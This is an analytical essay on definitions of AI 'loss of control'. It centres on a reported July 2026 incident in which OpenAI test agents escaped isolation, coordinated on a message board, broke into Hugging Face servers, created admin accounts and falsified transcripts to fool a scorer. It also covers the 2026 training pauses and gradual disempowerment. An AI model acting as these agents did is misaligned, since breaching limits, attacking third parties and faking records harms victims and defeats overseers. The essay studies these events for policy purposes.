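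Chin and colleagues count indirect influence as control when it reliably leads to the result people want. For example, a delivery company can offer its drivers a bonus for arriving on time, even though it does not steer their trucks. By that standard, American regulators have had more success than Chinese ones. In March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers stopped American trading on four days, and no large company's shares sold for a penny. But on 24 August 2015, trading in individual shares and funds paused nearly 1,300 times, and some of those pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. The authorities can probably keep prices from becoming absurd, but they cannot keep them from falling, so they have control over a fairly narrow goal.

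The cancelled trades are harder for Watson and Brezovec to explain. The exchanges simply decided that the sales did not count, and the shares went back to their former owners. They did not have to nudge traders and wait for a response. Watson and Brezovec could reply that the exchanges are part of the market, so the market changed itself from within. That may be correct, but it makes their claim less discouraging, because people could then sometimes command a social system from the right position inside it.

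Even so, the exchanges' power to cancel trades probably had the unwanted effect of driving some buyers away during the crash. If a firm bought a share for $15 and sold it a minute later for $35, and the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it did not have. Firms told the investigators that they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules, so that firms could tell beforehand which trades the exchanges would cancel.

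### When more control would be worse

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) objects instead to the assumption that control is good and losing it is bad. As Chin and colleagues report, he thinks self-control is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as the extreme case. He concludes that some forms of control over AI might not be good either. Vacek (2023) replied that people should want limited but considerable control over AI.

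A slave owner's control is real even though it is wrong, so Nyholm's point is not an objection to either definition. But his point does affect what people should conclude when they find that something is out of control. If a government fixed the price of every share, there would never be a flash crash, but investors could no longer trade at prices that reflect what many independent people think, which is the main reason they use a stock market.

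Chin and colleagues reply that their definition requires only the ability to reach one's own goals, not control over anyone else. They add, following the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, that keeping control at a higher level can require giving it up at a lower one. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock where he wants without deciding where each sheep steps. Regulators could likewise keep prices orderly without setting any of them.

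This is only a partial answer, because giving one person more control often leaves someone else with less. Chin and colleagues describe a version of this problem as a trade-off between alignment and variety. Making the parts of a system serve a common goal usually limits how they can respond to trouble. For example, the SEC could have required market makers to keep buying large amounts at near-normal prices during any fall. Investors would have had more control over what they got for their shares, but market makers would have had less control over their losses. Some would probably have left the business, leaving fewer buyers in the next crash.

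The SEC chose a milder rule. From December 2010, market makers' quotes for the largest companies generally had to be within 8 percent of the best price available, but a market maker could satisfy the rule by offering to buy just 100 shares.

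## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and definitions of AI loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as answer questions. About a week later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible and then shut them down. It had nothing in place comparable to the device in Chicago that stopped trading during the flash crash before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

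The agents did things that OpenAI had not authorised and did not want, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew. Official definitions of "AI loss of control" differ on whether such a case counts. The system is a network of agents, computers and staff at OpenAI, together with the Hugging Face servers that the agents reached. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability without letting them hack anyone, and Hugging Face wanted to keep intruders out.

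### What the definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition doesn't require harm, so an unstoppable AI system that only calculated digits of pi would fit the wording.

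*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, adopts the definition on the grounds that it covers only catastrophic or existential risks, which need more urgent treatment. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that people could permanently lose control without a catastrophe. The definition therefore assumes that harm usually follows loss of control, but doesn't require it.

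The safety report's 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses those words. If the only way to stop an AI system were to switch off every data centre in a country for a month, there would still be a clear path, so the older wording arguably would not cover the case. The report's 2026 wording would cover it, because the cost would be extreme.

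The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes the code as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By this wording, control can be lost without causing harm and even if it can be recovered. It is less clear whether the wording requires that nobody has control, since "humans" could mean everyone or only the people in charge of the model.

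The word "or" is also ambiguous. When we say someone has lost the ability to read or write, we mean they can do neither. If the code uses "or" the same way, people lose control only when they can't direct the model, can't modify it and can't shut it down. Otherwise, losing any one of these abilities is enough.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, prefer the broader reading. Their example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They think the EU code covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The 2025 safety report would not cover it, because control was easy to regain.

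Companies write their own safety frameworks mainly to decide in advance which models need stronger safeguards, so the frameworks deal more with what a model could do than with what has happened. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's framework concentrates on ways the company could fail to understand and oversee its models. It gives examples of capabilities that would make oversight harder, such as recognising a test or behaving differently when monitored. A model could have these capabilities while still being fully under human control and having harmed nobody. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, a list that does not name loss of control.

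*The Missing Boundary* (2026) contains the least demanding definition. It counts a loss of control if, at some time *t*, three things are true:

- the agent takes an action outside the set that its operator has authorised;
- the action changes something observable in the outside world;
- no safeguard interrupts the change.

Under this definition, an agent that only plans a forbidden action, or attempts one that a safeguard blocks, does not count as loss of control. Anyone with good logs can apply the test, but saving a file in the wrong folder and breaking into a bank both count. Because the operator decides what is authorised, a criminal who tells his agent to attack a hospital has not lost control of it.

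Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control, for example by disabling a monitor. In passive loss, people stop exercising control, as doctors would if they routinely approved an AI system's prescriptions without reading them. The Singapore Consensus covers both, while the safety report's section on loss of control concentrates on active loss. Passive loss has no clear starting date, much like a city's growing dependence on cars.

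### From the first messages to the last shutdown

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

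OpenAI had not meant those agents to communicate. But on 12 May, during earlier training, an agent had left a note asking others for a missing file, and a message board grew out of such notes. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

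In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team cut off the agents' access, which also wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not know how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

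The best account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

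The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on.

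By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack had begun to wind down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended at about the same time. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its systems, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite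 detail. OpenAI had connected the attack with its own agents nine days after it began and about a day after the alert. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert. On 20 July it cut the agents' connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model and closely related models, and had locked away the files containing them. They had missed a little-used version, which they found and shut down on 29 July.

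These dates come mostly from OpenAI. METR did not examine how the company detected or contained the agents, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the period METR could study. METR's own findings also have a weakness, because the transcripts were so long that its investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no sign that these agents had lied to them but could not rule it out.

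### Was it a loss of control?

The table applies each definition to the incident.

| | Must there be harm? | Must nobody have control? | Must recovery be out of reach? | Was July 2026 a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***International AI Safety Report 2026*** | No | Yes | Yes, or extremely costly | No |
| **Singapore Consensus** | No | Yes | There must be no clear path to it | Probably not |
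| **EU code of practice** | No | Unclear | No | Yes, if losing one ability is enough |
| **Meta's framework** | No | No | No | It concerns capabilities more than events |
| ***The Missing Boundary*** | No, only an unauthorised effect | No | No | Yes, from May |

The incident is easiest to classify under the safety report's definition. OpenAI says the response caused significant cost and delays, and it later paused some of its training, but it regained control in days with ordinary security work. In the four-cell table of conflicts and remedies, the incident belongs with the badly timed traffic lights that an engineer can reset.

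The safety report's other requirement, that the agents be outside anyone's control, is harder to assess. If control means the capacity to intervene, OpenAI had it on 11 July, because its staff could have ended the tests at any time. But they did not know that they needed to, like the machine operator Norbert Wiener described, who has a working off switch but does not know when to use it. As far as METR could tell, the attack wound down because runs ended, before OpenAI had received the alert that led to its response, so the way it ended is poor evidence that anyone was in control that weekend.

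The incident counts as a loss of control under the broader reading of the EU code, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, but not under the narrower reading, because OpenAI could still shut them down. *The Missing Boundary* would date the loss of control to 26 May at the latest, almost eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, and no safeguard had stopped them.

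OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models are now capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. This treats the incident as a warning of a loss of control rather than an example of one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder description, but that description is also correct under the safety report's definition, which OpenAI did not write.

Other industries use "loss of control" more broadly. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path. Pilots train to recover from this, and when they succeed, people still say that control was lost. By that usage, OpenAI lost control in July and then regained it.

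If the incident was a loss of control at all, it was mostly an active one. Agents got around OpenAI's barriers, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These were meant to fool the scorer, but the same skill could also fool staff who read the records. The incident also involved something close to passive loss, because OpenAI did not monitor its models' written reasoning in these tests, though it already did so in many training runs, and the staff who saw the alert in June let the test continue.

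### Whose control?

The staff who ran the tests lost the most control over their own work. They wanted each agent to work alone on an isolated computer and use only the weakness that the task specified. Hundreds of agents did none of this, which made the tests unsafe and the scores less informative. The staff could still end the runs.

OpenAI as a company is a harder case because its knowledge was scattered among its employees. Some had seen the message board in May and others had traced an alert to it in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand the board's importance. A company's employees can together know enough to stop something even if none of them knows enough individually. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so even the company's technical control over its own machines was no longer secure.

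Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, but it had never controlled the agents. From its perspective, this was an ordinary break-in, except that the intruder was unusual. It could replace stolen credentials and repair its servers, but it could not switch off the agents.

The public had no control over any of this. In OpenAI's account, private companies noticed, traced and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI decided which dates METR could study and which confidential details METR had to leave out of its report. Laws give the public some influence, but they depend on definitions too. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires developers to report certain losses of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so the incident would not qualify as a reportable loss of control under that law.

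### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues want to treat loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They rate it by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

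To see where published scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They converted each cost into a score, on which $1 is 0 and $550 trillion, their figure for human extinction, is 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a threshold the US government used for national-level events. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15 and that of 550 trillion is about 14.74, so the limit scores 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or about 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss ten times as large scores only about 7 points higher.

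The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, which scores about 71, so none of them was a deviation. The concrete scenarios in the literature are therefore all far worse than the July incident, whose direct damage was almost certainly well below $1.4 billion. By this scheme the incident was a deviation. The classification could change if the cost of OpenAI's delayed research counts as damage, but counting it would be odd, since the company chose the delay as a precaution.

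The method is limited because Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately and used the same cost figure for both scores. They argue that harm that lasts longer usually costs more. But with one figure for both scores, their graph cannot show a terrible harm that someone stops within an hour, or a small one that nobody can stop. The agents' unauthorised activity in 2026 did fairly little damage but continued for weeks. It was hard to interrupt mainly because the people who could have stopped it did not understand what they were seeing. Once they did, the most urgent work took a few days.

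### A finding that comes too late

If a definition of loss of control requires recovery to be impossible, engineers cannot confirm a loss of control until they have run out of things to try, because any untried measure might still work. By then the finding would be accurate but useless, and a government that waited for it before using emergency powers would always use them too late.

This objection is a little too strong, because people can sometimes tell in advance that something will be beyond recovery, as a gunner knows before he fires a shell that he can't call it back. Under the 2026 wording, officials can also estimate during an emergency whether recovery will be extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses its definition to describe hypothetical scenarios, not to trigger an alarm. For earlier signs, it points to what AI systems can do, whether they tend to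 use those abilities against people's intentions, and how much access people give them.

However, those signs can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 the same report said AI agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, agents kept a joint project going for days because new agents could read the messages earlier ones had left. This was far from an irrecoverable loss of control, but it suggests that officials should not rely on being able to tell how close such a loss is.

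Grading is a better answer because people can act on a low grade and revise it later. American fire services report the percentage of a wildfire's edge they have contained, and they send crews before they know whether the fire will destroy a town. Similarly, an AI developer could class any unauthorised internet access as a deviation, stop the run, and raise the grade if it later found that agents had reached another company.

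For this to work, the grades have to depend on things people can observe at the time. The cost of an incident is a poor choice, since nobody could have known on 11 July what the attack would eventually cost. The highest grades also have the original problem. For instance, level 5 on the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is a fundamental compromise in which corrective measures are ineffective, and people can learn that the measures are ineffective only by trying them. This matters less on a graded scale, because people would already have had reason to act at the lower levels.

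A broad scale may also produce too many alarms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. If officials called each of these a loss of control, people might soon stop listening, a danger Stix and colleagues describe as crying wolf. Calling most of them deviations would avoid this but could make them easier to ignore.

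The alert of 27 June shows how easily that can happen. The staff on call found the cause and decided that it was not serious enough to stop the test. A grade would have helped only if it had required them to act. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity after its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also estimates, now that it knows what to look for, that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

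## The AI training pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or delayed work on new models for safety reasons. Three years earlier, Heystee had predicted that calls for a pause would achieve nothing. Heystee argued that the social forces behind AI "do not listen to such calls and arguments", so people's ability to limit or direct technical development would be "marginal at best".

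The prediction looked sound at the time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

Heystee's prediction is about a whole industry, including the companies that build the most capable models, their staff and investors, and the governments that could regulate them. The purpose at stake is the public's wish that AI not grow more powerful faster than people can make it safe, a wish the heads of the leading companies say they share. The prediction is that the industry ignores calls to slow down and that nobody could slow it down much.

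### What stopped, and for how long

In 2023, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a call to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

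OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company classes as critical. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on products for customers continued. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

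The September pause was wider but shorter. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

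Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

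The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

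### A company, an industry and a government

At least two companies slowed down at some cost to themselves. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that work under its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

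The companies may not have been responding to anyone's call. OpenAI paused after its own models escaped. A company whose agents attack other businesses risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it would have had reason to stop even if nobody had asked. Ellul could describe the pause as a technical repair of a technical fault.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence against Heystee because it did not follow an incident. But it was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which any company would want to do. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to prospective investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

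The industry as a whole did not pause. Two days after OpenAI stopped training in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore favours a pause that laboratories in several countries would begin together and that others could verify.

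Development also got faster despite the pauses. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a company working at double speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. It would have to stop for half of every year to return to its old pace. Anthropic did not stop completely, since its smaller-scale research continued.

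The US government chose not to slow the industry. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the states have led regulation so far and that calls for new federal restrictions are growing.

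A government may have the power to act even when it declines to, as Congress had the power to regulate steamboat boilers while it declined to do so. A federal law could bind every American AI company at once, but not Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind in nearly all cases.

### A waiting period between models

Anthropic also announced an experiment relevant to self-augmentation, Ellul's claim that each technical advance brings on the next. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the acceleration they had found. If each model speeds up work on its successor, the time between generations shrinks, but a fixed wait sets a minimum.

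Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The table shows the effects of different waits if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

| Wait | Added time if a generation takes 180 days | Added time if a generation takes 30 days | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 8 percent | 47 percent | 26 |
| **60 days** | 33 percent | 200 percent | 6 |
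| **90 days** | 50 percent | 300 percent | 4 |

Anthropic's rule would therefore make little difference while new generations take many months, but it would matter much more if they came to take weeks. The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic also exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself which research qualifies.

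UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the choice of a 14-day pause, instead of the recommended 60 to 90 days, to pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, since a company that paused alone for 90 days could lose most of its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months.

### Do the pauses refute Heystee?

Anyone who thinks the pauses refute Heystee can point out that the heads of two leading companies publicly argued for limits on AI development and, as Lotz notes, acknowledged that slowing down put a company at a competitive disadvantage. One of the people calling for slower development in 2026 ran one of the companies, whereas Heystee writes as though the people who call for a pause were separate from the forces that drive AI development.

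Scientists have paused research before. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories largely complied until researchers agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. Most of those laboratories, however, relied on public grants rather than on investors who expected a return.

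The opposite reading is that Heystee should have expected short, voluntary pauses by single companies. Anthropic withdrew its firmest commitment in February, when it might have lost its position by pausing. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. He has also said that even slight proposals for restraint set trillions of dollars of capital against him.

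Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can tell when the work counts as ready, so the company judges its own pause. The newsletter also takes the share price's rise on the day of the announcement as a sign that investors did not see the six weeks as costly. This is weak evidence because, as the newsletter notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

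If every short pause confirms the prediction, its defenders need to say what length of pause would refute it. A reasonable standard is whether people can delay dangerous abilities long enough to make them safe. But experts disagree about how long that is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026) thinks, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating.

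A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if Amodei is right, whereas Lifland's view would make six weeks marginal by almost any standard.

The pauses refute the claim that AI companies never listen. They also support a weaker version of Heystee's other claim, that in 2026 nobody directed the speed of the industry as a whole. Nobody has tested whether anyone could have directed it, because the governments with authority over the largest companies did not try. UA.News reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and thinks only a law can make every company comply. A waiting period passed by Congress would test Heystee's prediction, which would become much less plausible if the companies obeyed and much more plausible if they evaded the law or moved abroad.

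### How people could lose the power to pause

The companies paused partly because they depend on people. Engineers can resign, customers can leave and courts can award damages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, explains how this kind of dependence could disappear.

The paper is about economies, states and cultures. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems also serve people because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a belief needs people to pass it on. Their argument is roughly this:

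1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI will be able to do more and more of what they need people for, often better or more cheaply.
3. Organisations that go on relying on people will lose ground to those that use AI, so most will switch.
4. As the need for people shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them, and people also lose the money and influence they would use to object.
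5. Losing influence over one system weakens people's influence over the others, so they cannot count on the state, for instance, to correct the economy.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Taxes illustrate the fourth step. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $70 billion of it from wages. If it neglects schools and hospitals until workers earn 10 percent less, it loses $7 billion. Now suppose AI companies pay $95 billion of the total and workers only $5 billion. The same neglect costs the government $0.5 billion, so its finance ministry has much less reason to object.

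Something similar may already happen in countries that depend on oil revenue. Many of their governments tax citizens lightly and are barely accountable to them. Political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

This supplies a mechanism that Ellul's theory lacks. Ellul allowed that enough people might refuse to go along with technological society, but he never showed why refusal would stop working. Refusal works when somebody needs what people withhold. The East German government fell in 1989 partly because it could not be sure that its police and soldiers would fire on their neighbours. A government with automated police would not have that worry. On this account, people can no longer bring a system back under human purposes when they have nothing left to withhold.

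A society organised for efficiency need not work against people, which leaves a gap in Heystee's argument that this one also helps to fill. A bakery run for profit feeds its customers because it needs their money, but if they lose their wages, it can seek the same profit by selling something else to somebody else. However, Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that lies mostly in the future. If they are right that societies still need people, there is reason to doubt Heystee's claim that ours is already out of control.

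### Objections to the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that this outcome is unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. People could then use such systems to protect their interests. For example, a shareholder who could not follow her company's affairs could have an AI system do so for her. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power.

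His objection is more persuasive about people who own shares than about everyone else. Many people own little apart from their ability to work, which would lose its value if the argument is right. They would depend on the state to share the wealth, and Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the state would have less reason to share it. Greenblatt's defenders could answer that people could still vote, and that good AI advice might help them vote in their own interest.

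Pensioners are some evidence for that answer. Most no longer work and none will be soldiers, yet rich democracies typically spend far more on pensions than on their armies. But workers also have reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to provide for their parents. It is hard to say how well the vote would protect people if almost nobody worked.

Needing people also does not guarantee treating them well. American plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly, which they could do because anyone who refused to work risked a whipping or worse. The first step of the argument is too simple. Being needed protects people only if they can safely refuse to provide what others need, which usually takes rights as well as economic value. The argument is then less general, but workers with the right to strike would still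 lose most of the benefit of that right if their employers no longer needed them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to doubt the second step. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that a growing share of jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. Slow change would give people longer to respond, but it is compatible with gradual disempowerment. The forecast about jobs contradicts that argument, because companies would still need people. METR's finding does not settle the disagreement, since it concerns well-specified tasks at a single AI company. But checking costs money, so a company that checks less can charge less than its competitors. Some of those jobs might therefore disappear unless the law or customers demand checking.

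AI companies may be among the first places where this dispute has practical effects. The employees who signed the July letter had some influence because the companies could not build new models without people like them. If AI systems did most of the research, the companies could more easily ignore such a letter. Lotz relays a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, though others strongly disagree and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

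OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might help prevent a sudden takeover, but they would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because an employer may replace a worker with a cheaper machine that is no more intelligent than she is.
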